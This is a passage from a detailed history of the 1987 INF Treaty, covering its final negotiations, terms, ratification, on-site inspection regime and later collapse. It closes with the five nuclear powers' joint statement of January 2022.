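The two sides then argued about the warheads for those missiles. Soviet negotiators wanted a written American commitment to destroy the warheads and suspected a trick when they did not get one. In a secret paper of 5 September, White House staff recommended keeping to the principle but assuring Moscow that the United States would not use the warheads for another purpose.

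Weinberger wanted the treaty to allow some missiles of these ranges with conventional warheads, but Reagan overruled him. The two sides also had to agree on a schedule for destruction, because one of them had much more to destroy. According to the State Department's record of a session that autumn, Shultz accepted a Soviet formula under which the two forces would become equal, at 150 warheads each, 70% of the way through the process.

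Shevardnadze visited Washington in mid-September, and the two governments announced an agreement in principle on INF and on holding a summit. When Shultz returned to Moscow on 23 October to fix the date, Gorbachev would not give him one. He wanted the summit to settle the main provisions of a START treaty too, and he called Shultz's position "foggy". Both foreign ministers said their experts could finish the INF text within two weeks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Hitch May Not Hurt Strategic Pact Drive, U.S. Aide Says*. An American diplomat told the newspaper that Gorbachev was "mistaken" if he expected Washington to change its position to get him to come.

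Gorbachev backed down within a week. In a letter dated 28 October, he proposed coming to Washington in the first ten days of December and asked that the two sides quickly settle how long both would stay in the ABM Treaty. Weinberger, who had fought Shultz for years, resigned in November. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Union, October 1986–January 1989* lists at least five more meetings between American and Soviet officials in Geneva on 23 and 24 November.

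Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in the East Room of the White House on the afternoon of 8 December. Nancy Reagan's astrologer had chosen the date and hour, according to Savranskaya and Blanton. Reagan took credit for the zero option, and Gorbachev said it was still "too early" to hand out laurels.

### What the treaty abolished

The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever kind of warhead they carried. The two countries had to destroy the missiles and their launchers but could keep the nuclear warheads. The treaty did not cover weapons on ships, submarines and aircraft, or the forces of other countries. According to the Los Angeles Times, the missiles accounted for about 5% of the two countries' nuclear warheads.

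| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intermediate-range (1,000–5,500 km) | 889 | 677 |
| Shorter-range (500–1,000 km) | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet Union destroyed exactly 1,000 more missiles than the United States, and shorter-range missiles accounted for 788 of that difference. In the intermediate-range class, which the two sides had been arguing about since 1981, the Soviet cut was only about a third larger than the American one, though the gap in warheads was wider because each SS-20 carried three. Most of the imbalance in missiles therefore resulted from the second zero, the elimination of shorter-range missiles, which Gorbachev offered in April without asking his generals.

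He had several reasons to accept it, the most important being that the American missiles threatened the Soviet Union directly, while the Soviet ones hardly threatened the United States. Removing an American missile was therefore worth more to Moscow than removing a Soviet one was to Washington. His supporters in the military made the same case by pointing to the risk that a local war would escalate, and this persuaded many officers to support the treaty despite the SS-23.

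The second zero also headed off a US buildup that Moscow did not want. Had the Soviet Union kept its shorter-range missiles, the United States would have claimed the right to build as many, most obviously the Pershing IB. Gorbachev told the Politburo on 9 July that including the SS-23 would "deliver a blow" to that missile. He acknowledged that the cuts were unequal but thought them justified if the aim was to clear Europe of nuclear weapons. His reasoning only makes sense if he had stopped requiring equal numbers of missiles, as the idea of reasonable sufficiency allowed.

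Gorbachev also expected the INF Treaty to lead to a START treaty with Reagan, which he hoped to sign in 1988. Yakovlev had persuaded him to accept the separate missile deal by presenting it as the way to START. Gorbachev could spare the missiles he was giving up, and he cared more about the START negotiations.

The military resisted all this. Officers who criticised the SS-23 decision at party meetings faced threats of disciplinary action, and the high command gave way only about a week before the summit. On 29 December, three weeks after the signing, the party members in the General Staff's treaty department met to air their complaints.

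### Ratification

In the United States, opposition to the treaty came from Reagan's fellow conservatives, who began campaigning against it before there was a text. In May 1987 *National Review*, which had done much for Reagan's rise, ran the cover line "Reagan's Suicide Pact", with an essay by Nixon and Kissinger inside. The *Washington Times* compared Reagan to Neville Chamberlain at Munich, and another critic called him "a useful idiot for Kremlin propaganda". The Joint Chiefs, who had resisted Reagan's larger plans after Reykjavik, did not seriously oppose the treaty, and neither did the Democrats who controlled the Senate.

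Their serious argument was the one West German conservatives had made about Soviet conventional forces. Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, was among those who made it. Kissinger also doubted that inspectors could reliably tell whether Moscow was complying.

Reagan had support against some of this criticism. Weinberger called the treaty "very good". When reporters suggested that he had resigned over it, he called this "ironic", since he had proposed it in the first place. The public also backed Reagan. A *Washington Post* poll published a week after the signing put his approval at 58%, up from 50%. It also found that 65% of Americans had a favourable impression of Gorbachev, slightly more than the share who viewed Reagan favourably.

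The Senate approved the treaty in May 1988 by 93 votes to 5, and it entered into force on 1 June. Vice President George H. W. Bush had told Gorbachev in a limousine on the way to the airport on 10 December 1987 that a Republican like himself would be better than a Democrat at reaching agreements with Moscow. Bush was running for president at the time, but the Senate vote supports his claim, because a Democratic president would probably not have won the same margin with the same text.

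### Did firmness pay, or did Washington miss a chance?

Weinberger saw the treaty as proof that one could negotiate from strength, and there is good evidence for his view. In October 1983, when the Soviets were about to walk out, Reagan wrote in his diary that "we can't keep changing our proposals every time they say nyet". Four years later Moscow accepted his proposal and added a second class of missiles to it. The historian Ronald Granieri, also in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, argues that Reagan meant the arms build-up and the zero option to go together from the start. Gorbachev's retreat in October 1987, when he tried to hold out for progress on START but came to Washington anyway, also supports Weinberger's view.

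Western firmness explains less about 1987 than about the years before it. The deployment of 1983 gave Moscow a reason to bargain, but in the Politburo notes of February the pressure comes from European opinion, the test explosion and the deadlock in Geneva. SDI, the programme on which Reagan was firmest, appears there as Gorbachev's reason for keeping the SS-20s. Washington also changed its position. In April it wanted to keep 100 warheads and a right to build new missiles, but the final treaty included neither. Granieri himself stresses that Reagan badly needed a success after Iran-Contra. Both leaders were therefore in a hurry, and Kohl made one of the concessions that the agreement required.

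The National Security Archive argues that the United States passed up much more than it got. Its documents record Soviet offers in 1987 on strategic arms, conventional forces, chemical weapons and several regional wars. The administration was too divided or too suspicious to explore most of them.

An agreement on strategic arms would have been the most valuable. In April Gorbachev offered a looser definition of laboratory testing, the issue that had prevented agreement at Reykjavik. In October he moved towards the American position on sub-limits and offered to keep fewer heavy missiles. Washington hardened its position for part of the year. Reagan's May instructions shortened the period for staying in the ABM Treaty from the ten years discussed at Reykjavik to seven and brought back sub-limits. His instructions for the summit called for explicit Soviet consent to tests in space, which Gorbachev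 had repeatedly refused to give.

The summit did make some progress on strategic arms. The joint statement of 10 December, as given by the State Department, confirmed the Reykjavik ceilings on delivery vehicles and warheads. It added a limit of 1,540 warheads on 154 heavy missiles and a cut of about half in the total weight Soviet missiles could carry. On missile defence, the two sides promised to observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972" for a period they did not specify. Each side could still interpret the treaty its own way, a disagreement they would have had to settle in a START treaty.

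More Soviet flexibility probably would not have produced START in 1988. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, told Akhromeyev during the summit that the Senate would reject any strategic treaty, however good, if people said it undermined SDI. He had an interest in saying so, but he may well have been right. The two sides also still disagreed about how to count bombers and sea-launched cruise missiles, and those problems were hard regardless of SDI.

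The case is stronger on conventional forces, because the Soviet advantage there was what the treaty's critics complained about. When Gorbachev raised the subject in Washington, Reagan was not prepared to discuss it. Akhromeyev conceded to the Joint Chiefs that there were imbalances in Europe and that the Soviet Union was ahead in tanks. The 25% cut that Moscow had proposed in 1986 would not have been enough by itself, because if both sides had made it, the Soviet lead would have stayed proportionally the same. But a year after the summit, Gorbachev announced large unilateral reductions at the United Nations, which suggests that he would have been willing to make cuts if there had been serious talks in 1987.

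American intelligence underestimated how much Gorbachev would concede. On 24 November, when the terms of the INF Treaty were nearly complete, Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, predicted that Gorbachev would agree only to reductions that "protect existing Soviet advantages". The treaty Gorbachev was about to sign required the Soviet Union to give up more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

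Not every refusal came from the United States, though. In July Gorbachev called for a "third zero", the removal of battlefield nuclear weapons from Europe. Thatcher had spent the spring trying to keep NATO from ever discussing it, and accepting it would have reopened the quarrel that the allies had just settled. Gorbachev does not seem to have felt cheated at the time. On 17 December he told the Politburo that the Washington summit had been "bigger than Geneva or Reykjavik".

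## Inspection: what Moscow conceded and how the treaty was checked

For most of the Cold War, the two governments checked each other's compliance with national technical means, chiefly satellites, because Moscow would not let inspectors in. Moscow began to relent in 1986, in talks unrelated to missiles. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived outside one in Utah.

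### From refusal to Stockholm

Scott Ritter, an inspector under the treaty, writes in The American Conservative that Moscow refused inspections for decades because it feared Washington would use the inspectors as spies. The fear had a practical basis, since Washington would probably have learned much more than Moscow from mutual inspections. Anyone could already learn a good deal about American forces from newspapers and congressional hearings, while the Soviet Union concealed even the size of its defence budget.

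The refusal limited what the two countries could agree on. In 1963 they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because they could not settle how many inspections to allow. In the 1970s they limited strategic weapons largely by counting things that satellites could see, such as missile silos. A 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions provided for on-site observers, but the United States had still not ratified it in 1987.

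Moscow first gave way on inspection in talks about military exercises. Since early 1984, 35 countries had been negotiating in Stockholm over how to make manoeuvres in Europe less alarming to neighbouring countries. Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, calls on-site inspection the most contentious issue there. At the end of August 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, came to Stockholm to announce that the Soviet Union would accept inspection of its territory. No holder of his post had visited a Western country before, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*.

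The delegations then argued about whose aircraft the inspectors would use. The Soviets wanted the host country to supply and fly them. As the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported, NATO feared that a host could stop an inspection by providing a defective plane, and it suggested using neutral ones.

They finished the agreement in September. It gave every participating state the right to inspect military activities on any other's territory within the European area it covered. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, the Soviet Union had never before accepted automatic inspection of conventional forces deep inside its territory. Soviet officers disliked the idea, and Lundin, in a policy brief on the conference, notes strong resistance from the military in several countries.

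Inspectors learn less from watching tanks on an exercise than from standing outside a missile factory, so the Stockholm agreement did not settle how much inspection Moscow would accept. But Gorbachev offered Reagan any form of verification at Reykjavik a few weeks later, and the principle of inspection was no longer in dispute.

### "Any time, any place"

On 12 March 1987, eight days after presenting a draft INF treaty, the United States proposed detailed rules for checking compliance. The two sides would exchange data, watch each other destroy missiles and monitor declared sites. They could also inspect "suspect sites" at short notice. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a suspect site was any place in either country, declared or not, where banned missiles and launchers could be.

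According to the National Security Archive, the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting this. In April Gorbachev offered Shultz more extensive inspections than Washington was prepared to accept. Matlock, the new American ambassador in Moscow, saw the change as a symbol of growing trust.

That summer, Weinberger was still sceptical about negotiating on-site inspection. In a memo among the White House papers in the Reagan Library's *INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Agreement Materials (3)*, he argued that two countries with enough trust to make it work would probably not need a treaty. This misunderstands the purpose of inspection, which governments want because they distrust each other. Each has to decide whether seeing the other side's bases is worth opening its own.

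Washington now had to make that decision itself. Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States, including at sites that had nothing to do with INF. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told the Senate that the government had weighed the benefits of suspect-site inspection against Soviet access to "sensitive facilities or privately owned property". The government chose something short of "anywhere, anytime". Private property was a problem only for the American side, because contractors owned the factories where much of the country's weapons work took place, while the Soviet state owned its arms plants.

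The agency's other reason was that the treaty had changed. Washington had proposed suspect-site inspection when each side was going to keep 100 warheads. It reconsidered in the summer of 1987, after Gorbachev had agreed to eliminate the missiles everywhere. A total ban is easier to check, so giving up suspect-site inspection weakened verification less than it would have in March. Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman and presidential candidate, had insisted on suspect-site inspection on demand as a condition for the treaty, but the treaty did not include it.

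Soviet negotiators were less open than Gorbachev. For several months they declined to start work on the format for exchanging data. They disagreed that inspections needed an element of surprise, and said a host needed time to arrange transport and prepare the site. They assumed at first that inspectors would only count the missiles their hosts showed them, while the Americans wanted inspectors to search any structure or container that could hide a missile.

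Moscow eventually conceded both points. Washington had offered to let the host country's aircraft carry the inspectors if the Soviets accepted the rest of the American procedures. NATO had objected to using the host's aircraft in Stockholm. The Soviet data arrived in four instalments, the last on 2 December, six days before the signing.

The United States also needed permission from five allies, since Soviet officers would inspect bases in Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. It signed an agreement with them in Brussels on 11 December. The allies confirmed their consent to Moscow in diplomatic notes, so they never had to negotiate with it directly. East Germany and Czechoslovakia did the same for American inspectors.

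### What the treaty required

Checking began with a memorandum attached to the treaty, in which each government listed its missiles and launchers as of 1 November 1987, base by base, with coordinates, photographs and site diagrams. The entry for Postavy, in what is now Belarus, lists nine SS-20s, nine launchers and nine garages. The governments updated the figures within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force and every six months after that, sending the updates through the nuclear risk reduction centres they had agreed on in September 1987.

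The United States and the Soviet Union had to keep their missiles at the listed sites until they destroyed them, except during journeys of up to 25 days, which they had to report. A missile anywhere else was a violation, even if the totals were correct.

Inspectors then checked the lists. The treaty text in the State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* provides for five main kinds of inspection.

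| Inspection | When | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 30 to 90 days after the treaty took effect | Compare what is at each site with the declared numbers |
| Elimination | Whenever a side destroyed missiles or launchers | Watch the destruction |
| Close-out | Within 60 days of a site's scheduled closure | Confirm that the missiles have gone and related work has stopped |
| Short-notice | 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for five | Look for missiles at declared sites, including closed ones |
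| Continuous monitoring | For up to 13 years | Check what leaves one factory on each side |

The short-notice quotas allowed each side 185 visits over 13 years.

Destruction had to be irreversible. Crews blew up ballistic missiles or burned their fuel in place, and they cut up cruise missiles and crushed the parts. Each side could also get rid of up to 100 missiles in the first six months by launching them. Washington opposed this at first because flight data could have helped Moscow keep a hidden force reliable. The two governments therefore barred the use of radio data from these flights, except for unencrypted signals needed for safety. General Roland Lajoie ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, which Washington had created in January 1988. In *The INF Treaty*, he describes leading the American team that watched the first Soviet missile being destroyed, at the Kapustin Yar test site that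 summer.

According to the inspection protocol reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, up to ten American inspectors flew to Moscow or Irkutsk for a short-notice inspection and named the base they wanted to see only after landing. The Soviets then had nine hours to get them there. When they arrived, their escorts told them how many missiles and launchers were at the base and gave them a diagram showing where each one was. The inspectors could post people at the exits and search any vehicle that could carry a missile before it left. They could also look into any building or container big enough to hold one, and they normally had 24 hours to complete the inspection.

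A long-standing fear of spying shaped many of the rules. Hosts examined the inspectors' equipment at the airport and impounded anything not needed for the inspection. Between visits, the equipment stayed in a storeroom that neither side could open alone. Inspectors could bring cameras, but only their escorts could take pictures. The escorts used instant film, and each side kept a print. Inspectors who lived at the factory gates could travel up to 50 km, but only for leisure and with their hosts' permission.

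The treaty also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding missiles from them, apart from ordinary cover during training. The United States also got help checking for SS-20s at bases for the SS-25, a permitted Soviet long-range missile. Up to six times a year, it could choose one of these bases and ask to see the missiles. The Soviets then had six hours to open the garage roofs and move the missiles outside, and had to leave them in view until twelve hours after the request. This right lasted until a START treaty took effect, or for three years at most.

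The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission to resolve disputes. It met whenever either government asked, but it had no judge who could rule against either one. If the two governments failed to agree, the aggrieved one could complain publicly or withdraw with six months' notice.

### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20

The SS-25 caused the hardest inspection problem. Its range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty's limits, so the Soviet Union could keep building it. It was assembling the missile in the same plant that had produced the SS-20, in Votkinsk, a closed city about 1,000 km north-east of Moscow.

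In October 1987 the Soviets told the Americans that the first stages of the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked alike, although they were not interchangeable. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, on similar railcars, so the Soviet Union could in theory have kept making SS-20s and shipped them as SS-25s. Richard Perle, who had left the Pentagon by then, told the White House in November that this was the kind of mistake Washington risked by negotiating in such a hurry.

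Washington had once proposed stationing inspectors at factory gates but had come to think it unnecessary, since the treaty banned production altogether. The Soviets now revived the idea and offered access to the gate at Votkinsk. In return, they got access to the gate of Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. Magna posed no comparable risk of confusion, but the Americans accepted inspectors there for reciprocity. On 2 July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived in Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors in Magna. They could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but not go inside.

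An official history, part of which appears as the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, explains how to tell the missiles apart. The SS-20 had two stages, and its second stage was 2.87 m long. The SS-25 had three, and its second stage was 3.07 m long. The inspectors therefore had to find a difference of 20 cm in a missile inside a closed canister. They went about it in stages:

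1. The plant told them in advance about any shipment large and heavy enough to contain an SS-20 or its longest stage.
2. They weighed and measured vehicles at the gate, and let through anything too small or too light.
3. If a large vehicle supposedly carried something other than a missile, the plant had to demonstrate that any large container inside did not hold one.
4. If it carried a missile, they measured the canister and could take an image through its wall to determine the length and diameter of the stages.
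5. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the stages inside.

Opening eight canisters a year would probably have missed a single illegal missile. If 50 missiles left the plant in a year and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 16% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would be about 86%. The openings could therefore deter production on a militarily significant scale, while the imaging covered every missile.

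The imaging system, an X-ray machine called CargoScan, also caused the most serious dispute of the treaty's first years. According to the official account, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a railcar carrying a missile left the plant on 1 March 1990, and the American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it. Soviet officials had objected to the system over X-ray safety and the storage of data on magnetic tape, and did not accept that it was ready. Both sides agreed to park the railcar in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days.

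On the evening of 9 March the Soviets announced that they were taking the missile away. They opened the canister when Peterson asked, but two more missiles left the same day without being scanned. James Baker, then secretary of state, protested to Shevardnadze. Experts from both governments went to Votkinsk, spent five days reviewing the procedures and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns. By the end of the month CargoScan was working, almost 21 months after the first Americans had arrived.

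The inspectors faced the same problem at former SS-20 bases that now housed SS-25s, where they told the missiles apart by their warheads. The SS-20 carried three and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons, which a detector could pick up through the canister. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes how an American team took reference readings from both missiles in the summer of 1989. If a later reading differed from the reference by more than 50%, the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, regardless of the readings.

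Most of the work was dull. Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived at Votkinsk in 1991, also worked 12-hour shifts at the gate. She described 30 people confined to about two and a half acres, who had to ask a day in advance to leave and were often refused. Some still got on well with their hosts. According to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, at least six couples who met at the Votkinsk gate married, and some people called INF the "International Nuptial Foundation".

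### What the inspections found

The published inspection totals contradict one another. In May 2001 an American official said, in remarks published by the State Department's International Information Programs, that the United States had carried out 540 inspections and the Soviet Union and its successors 311, for a total of 851. Another International Information Programs text lists 851 inspections by the United States and 540 by the other side, and the specialist journal Disarmament Diplomacy repeated these figures.

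The second version looks like a misreading of the combined total as the American one. An earlier count by the On-Site Inspection Agency, available from the Federation of American Scientists, listed 452 American inspections and 270 foreign ones, which fits the official's figures much better. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) reports the Russian defence ministry's figure of 440 inspections by the Russian side, though the ministry may have counted differently. In any case, the United States had more to inspect, with 133 sites in the former Soviet Union against 31 American ones.

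Each side used all 60 of its short-notice inspections in the first three years. By the end of May 1991 they had destroyed every missile they had declared. In December 1988, after about 150 inspections, Lajoie told a Latvian journalist that the Soviets were keeping to the treaty "irreproachably". The official history describes quarrels over procedure, the worst of them over CargoScan, but mentions no hidden missile found at a declared site.

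That record is limited because inspectors went only to the places the treaty specified. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty and had not declared. The Americans learned about them from this disclosure, not from an inspection.

### Why zero was easier to check than a limit

Some American officials had expected verification to go worse. In July 1987 Carlucci, then national security adviser, warned the White House chief of staff that Arms Control and Disarmament Agency director Kenneth Adelman had testified to only 30 to 40% confidence in verification. Kemp thought verification would be "hopeless" if Moscow kept mobile SS-20s in Asia. The Soviets gave up those missiles later that month, which resolved Kemp's objection and some of Adelman's.

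Under the Reykjavik terms, the Soviet Union would have kept about 33 SS-20s. If a satellite had photographed one on a road in Siberia, analysts could not have said whether it was legal. To prove a violation, they would have had to account for all the permitted mobile missiles at about the same time. With a limit of zero, a single confirmed missile is enough to prove a violation.

A permitted force also makes a secret one easier to hide. The permitted force needs crews, spare missiles, repair shops and occasional test flights, and a government could use all of these to maintain extra missiles. Once the limit was zero, the two sides could ban production and flight tests and close the bases. A country might still have hidden missiles in a warehouse, but it could not have tested them or openly trained anyone to fire them, and it would have grown less confident each year that they worked.

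Inspection under the treaty worked best on large, easily recognised objects. A missile needs a big launcher and a special railcar, and inspectors can count it, measure it and watch it burn. They can do much less with a nuclear warhead. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said one reason for letting both sides keep their warheads was the difficulty of verifying that they had been destroyed.

Even so, a total ban does not help much when a permitted weapon looks like a banned one, as the SS-25 did. Cruise missiles are even harder to tell apart. The treaty defined their range as the distance they could fly before running out of fuel. An inspector can measure the length of a ballistic missile's second stage, but cannot tell from the outside of a cruise missile whether it will fly 450 km or 550 km.

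### The end of inspections and of the treaty

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, six of the new states had sites open to inspection. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took an active part in carrying out the treaty, while Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, which had one site each, left most of the work to them. In December 2000 the four active states and the United States agreed in Geneva on how to end the factory monitoring, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000).

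The inspections ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban on the missiles had no end date. Without inspections, the parties had to rely on satellites and other intelligence, as the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* explained. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk to monitor long-range missiles under the START treaty.

A dispute over a cruise missile ended the treaty. In its annual compliance reports from 2014 onwards, the State Department accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new ground-launched missile. Russia Matters identifies the missile as the SSC-8, the American name for Russia's 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly as far as 500 km. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, in particular with missile-defence launchers in Europe that it said could fire cruise missiles.

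By 2014 the inspections had been over for 13 years. Even if they had continued, they might not have settled the matter, because short-notice visits covered only the sites listed under the treaty, and a new missile could have been built and based elsewhere. The Special Verification Commission still existed, but it could act only if both governments agreed.

President Donald Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the United States suspended its participation and gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and Russia suspended its own participation the same day. The treaty lapsed six months later, on 2 August.

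Russia then promised not to deploy ground-launched missiles of these ranges in any region before the United States did. In November 2024 it fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. On 4 August 2025 the Russian foreign ministry said it no longer considered itself bound by the promise, citing American deployments in Europe and Asia.

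## The five nuclear powers' restatement of January 2022

Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the formula in the joint statements from their 1987 Washington summit and 1988 Moscow summit. Leaders rarely used it over the next thirty years. Interest returned when the arms control treaties began to lapse.

### The campaign to revive it

In March 2019, a month after the United States gave notice that it would leave the INF Treaty, Joan Rohlfing (2019) of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington advocacy group, told Congress that the American and Russian presidents should jointly reaffirm the principle, perhaps with Britain, France and China. Shultz made the same appeal to Trump and Vladimir Putin in a *Wall Street Journal* article that year, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing*. His co-authors were William Perry,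 a former defence secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former senator.

Moscow wanted to reaffirm the principle, but Washington was reluctant. In 2020 the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that the Americans had refused to do so for two years, according to Interfax's *Russia able to ensure its security if New START Treaty isn’t extended*. He wanted wording "no weaker" than in the documents the Soviet Union had signed. The idea of a joint declaration in 1985 had also come from Moscow.

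President Joe Biden agreed to reaffirm the formula when he met Putin in Geneva on 16 June 2021. They did so in *Joint Statement by President Biden and President Vladimir Vladimirovich Putin of Russia* (Biden and Putin, 2021), which is three short paragraphs long. They also cited their recent extension of New START, a 2010 treaty that capped each country's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, and promised a "Strategic Stability Dialogue" to prepare for future arms control.

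The two governments wanted different things from this dialogue, which was not a negotiation. *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Reif and Bugos, 2021) reports that the United States wanted to discuss a successor to New START, the end of the INF Treaty and Russia's newest nuclear weapons. Lavrov wanted to include everything, "offensive and defensive", that affected strategic stability. His deputy, Sergei Ryabkov, spoke of a possible "package of interrelated arrangements", a milder version of the link Gromyko had insisted on in 1985. Biden said it would take six months to a year to find out whether the dialogue mattered.

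Putin and Xi Jinping, China's president, endorsed the formula in a statement of their own on 28 June. Networks of former officials and experts then called on all five recognised nuclear powers to do so together, in APLN's *A Nuclear War Cannot Be Won and Must Never be Fought*. Britain and France had not yet endorsed the formula. According to the European Leadership Network, a think tank that supported the campaign, some British and French officials argued in private that it would change nothing because their policy already implied it. Others feared it would add to the pressure on them to revise their nuclear policies. The two governments were reportedly considering a longer version with caveats.

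The European Leadership Network also claimed that the 1985 statement had "paved the way" for the INF and START treaties. This overstates its effect, since the INF talks gained little from it. Campaigners had a better argument, which was that the declaration demanded little of governments and relations were poor.

### How the five agreed

The five governments' deadline for a joint statement was 4 January 2022, when the next review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was due to open in New York. The treaty lets the five keep nuclear weapons for the time being in return for a promise to work towards disarmament, and its members meet every few years to review progress. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, thought one motive for the statement was to placate countries that were tired of waiting for the five to disarm.

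The conference was postponed again because of Covid, but the five published their text anyway, simultaneously, on 3 January. Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, said the five considered it important enough to stand alone. She also said it was "formulated on our initiative", according to TASS's *Joint statement of five nuclear powers’ leaders initiated by Russia*.

Fu Cong, the senior arms control official at China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, claimed some of the credit for Beijing. He said China had nudged the others towards the formula and pushed for a line about not targeting one another, according to the ministry's *Director-General of the Department of Arms Control of the Foreign Ministry* (2022). Both accounts could be true if Moscow proposed the statement and Beijing added to it. The Americans said less about the drafting, though a State Department spokesman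 called the result "extraordinary", according to TASS's *US pleased with joint P5 statement* (2022).

Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, told TASS that diplomats had negotiated the text through their usual channels. The leaders did not meet to agree on it, whereas Reagan and Gorbachev had spent two days in 1985 arguing about weapons in person.

Russia had by then massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine and was demanding security guarantees from the West. It was to discuss them with the United States on 10 January, NATO on the 12th and a wider group of European states on the 13th. A commentary in *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank, called the statement's language on avoiding military confrontation "particularly relevant" to those meetings. Lavrov had been asking for such a statement since about 2018, so it seems more likely that a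 long-standing Russian request was met at a convenient time than that Moscow wanted the statement as cover for an invasion.

### The P5 text, clause by clause

The five leaders began by calling the avoidance of war between nuclear-weapon states and the reduction of strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". Zakharova took this to cover conventional war as well, as the equivalent clause had in 1985. But the clause covers only wars between such states, so it did not apply to an attack on Ukraine, which had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s.

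The leaders then restated the formula and added that nuclear weapons, while they exist, should serve to defend, deter aggressors and prevent war. This looks like the sort of caveat that Britain and France were said to want. It excludes very little, because every nuclear power describes its own weapons as defensive.

The leaders then stressed the importance of complying with existing arms control agreements and restated their decades-old NPT duty to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. They did not say where or when they would negotiate, or about which weapons.

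The leaders also promised to strengthen their own national safeguards against unauthorised or unintended use. They reaffirmed that none of their weapons were aimed at each other or at any other state, a more specific pledge but one that is nearly impossible to check. An inspector at Votkinsk could measure a missile's stages, but nobody can see from outside which coordinates are in its guidance computer, and a crew can change them within minutes.

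The closing passage includes the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons and respect for each other's "security interests and concerns", two ideas that Moscow had failed to get into the 1985 statement. The second resembles the phrase about legitimate security interests in Shevardnadze's draft. Zakharova singled it out, and it suited the Russian government, which was about to present its security demands to NATO. The 2022 statement has no counterpart to the 1985 promise not to seek military superiority. The five said only that they intended to keep seeking diplomatic ways to "prevent an arms race", which SIPRI thought was rather late because they were already in an arms race.

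| | Geneva, November 1985 | Biden and Putin, June 2021 | P5, January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons named | Strategic arms and INF missiles | None | None |
| Negotiation | Nuclear and space talks, already under way | A dialogue to prepare for later talks | None, only the general NPT duty |
| Deadline | None, but a promise of further summits | None | None |
| Means of checking | To be negotiated along with the limits | None | None |

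SIPRI described the P5 statement as "noticeably free of any concrete commitments" and the 1985 one as full of them. This overstates the difference, since much of the 1985 text was vague too. But Reagan and Gorbachev were referring to missiles on which both governments had already made offers, whereas the five leaders in 2022 had no joint negotiation to refer to.

### What followed

Fu Cong told reporters the next day that China would continue modernising its nuclear arsenal, but he denied that it was expanding. DW's *China* (2022) contrasted this with a Pentagon forecast that China could have 700 warheads by 2027. Outside estimates at the time put China's arsenal at about 350 warheads. By November 2026 it had more than 600, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), which fits the Pentagon's forecast much better than Fu's denial.

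Russia's talks with the West failed, and it invaded Ukraine on 24 February, 52 days after the statement. That morning Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. In September he said he would use every means available to defend Russian territory, and that he was not bluffing.

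Washington broke off the dialogue that Biden and Putin had announced in Geneva. The dialogue had lasted three meetings, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

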